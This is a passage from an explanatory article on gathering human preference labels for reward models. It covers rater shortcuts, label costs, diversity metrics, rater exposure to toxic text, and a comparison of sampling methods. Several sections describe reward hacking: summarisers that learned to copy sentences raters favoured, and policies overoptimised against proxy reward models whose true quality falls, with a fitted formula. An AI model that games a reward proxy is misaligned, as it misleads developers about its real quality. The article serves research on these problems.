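| Different answers of equal quality | 50% | 50% | How raters weigh the differences |
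| Different answers, one somewhat better | 73% | 61% | Which differences matter, and how much |
| A coherent answer and gibberish | 99.8% | 99.5% | Almost nothing after the first few |
| Two pieces of gibberish | 50% | 50% | Nothing useful |

Agreement between raters is therefore a poor guide to whether a label was worth buying. A developer who discards every pair on which raters disagree will remove pairs of nearly identical responses, but will also lose the difficult trade-offs that exploration is supposed to find.

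The formula also assumes that raters share the same values and disagree only because of noise. Two raters with opposite values can disagree about a pair even if each would make the same choice every time. Asking each rater about the pair again would distinguish noise from a difference in values, but would require more labels.

Developers can label some incoherent text automatically. In the music project, a script checked for files that wouldn't play and for known repetitive patterns, and marked the faulty tune as the loser. It produced about 18,000 of the roughly 25,500 ratings, saving about 100 hours of human work. But the experimenter later worried that the reward model had learned to recognise broken files instead of good music because these easy cases dominated the data.

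### What 60,000 labels taught a summariser

Raters under time pressure use shortcuts, and a reward model can learn the shortcut instead of the quality the developer wanted. This may have happened when Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on 60,000 labels and the models mostly copied whole sentences. They told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are also quick to check, so raters may have favoured them.

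The raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But a program that needs no training and returns the first three sentences of the source beat the trained model in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news. At $1 per label, the model's 60,000 labels would have cost a developer $60,000.

Collecting more labels did not reliably help. The model trained with 60,000 labels won 40% of comparisons against a version trained with 30,000 on Reddit posts, but 62% on news.

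The copies' one real advantage was accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries to be accurate. A version first trained on human-written summaries copied much less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. The raters' preference for copies was therefore partly reasonable, and the results don't show how much of it came from haste.

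Raters' shortcuts are a particular problem for exploration because unfamiliar answers take longer to check. Suppose a sampler produces an accurate paraphrase, but a hurried rater chooses a copy of the source text because it is easier to verify. Training then makes such paraphrases even rarer. No rule for selecting pairs can correct this if the same raters judge them all.

Gleave and Irving suggest using any savings from collecting fewer labels to improve label quality. At 30 seconds each, 200,000 comparisons take about 1,670 hours. In the same time, labelers could make 20,000 comparisons at five minutes each.

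### Labels and scores that mislead

Some labels concern text that the final policy would never produce. In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, infomax disproportionately chose responses from small, older models, whose erratic quality made them hard to predict. The winners in its pairs averaged 3.67 on the judge's 1-to-5 scale, compared with 4.52 for random pairs. Such labels can still improve a reward model's general accuracy, but they provide little information about which of two good answers is better.

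A reward model can also mislead the policy on text unlike its training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised responses against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, they described the true gain by

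R(d) = d(a − bd), with d = √KL,

where KL is the divergence from the original policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, best-of-16 gives a gain of 0.90, best-of-150 gives the maximum of 1.00 and best-of-1,000 gives only 0.95. The last 850 candidates cost money and make the result worse. Rafailov and colleagues later found a similar rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model.

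Adding new labels for the faulty text doesn't always solve the problem. The music experimenter rated the output after each run and added the ratings to the data, but later runs still collapsed into a few repeated notes. A stronger KL penalty only made the collapse sudden instead of gradual. The reward model was small and was trained on few human ratings, so a larger project might have done better.

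Measures of variety can be just as misleading. The MuCoLa tests measure the share of token pairs that are distinct. Random strings score close to the maximum on this measure, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and repeats are rare. Twenty-five sensible answers to the same question must share some phrases, so they score lower. A developer who tunes a sampler on this measure alone will pay raters to read odd wording. Having people check a small sample for differences in ideas costs little compared with a full round of labels.

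Exploration can also expose raters to more harmful text. Even GPT-2 produced some toxic text for about half of the harmless prompts in those tests. If one response in a thousand is abusive, raters comparing 20,000 random pairs would see an abusive response in about 40 of them. With sixteen candidates per prompt, a selection rule that favours unusual text could raise that number to as many as about 320. This is still fewer than the 400 or so in 200,000 random pairs, but each rater would see abuse more often per hour. Filtering the candidates protects raters, but the reward model then needs labels from another source to learn that such text is bad.

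### Costs and failures by method

The methods also differ in how much access to the model they require. A developer who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use its gradients or retrain it. The last column of the table covers both human labels for training and human judgements of the output.

| Method | Extra computation | Access needed | Typical failure | Tests with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
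| Gradient search over relaxed text | 15 to 20 times ordinary generation for MuCoLa | Weights and gradients | Garbled or repetitive text | Fluency of the output |
| Perturbed logits | Usually negligible | Logits or a temperature setting | New wording without new ideas, or accumulated errors | Quality and variety of stories |
| Reweighted sampling | 1.5 times for PILAF, n times for best-of-n | Samples and scores; logits for some methods | Kinds of response missing from the samples stay missing | None for the pair samplers, which used reward models |
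| Prompting for several varied answers | Little | Samples | Variety only in the qualities that the prompt suggests | Variety of the output, and a public dataset of human comparisons |
| Training for variety | A training run | Retraining | Lower quality if variety has too much weight | Mainly automatic measures |
| Exploration bonuses | A training run, and extra scoring for some methods | Retraining; hidden states for some methods | Rewards for odd text or for errors in the reward model | No new human labels for training |
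| Uncertainty-guided selection | 8 to 50 times as many responses per label, plus an ensemble | Samples, and a reward model that can be retrained | Pairs that don't suit the purpose, or candidates that are all alike | No gain over random choice on stored human labels |
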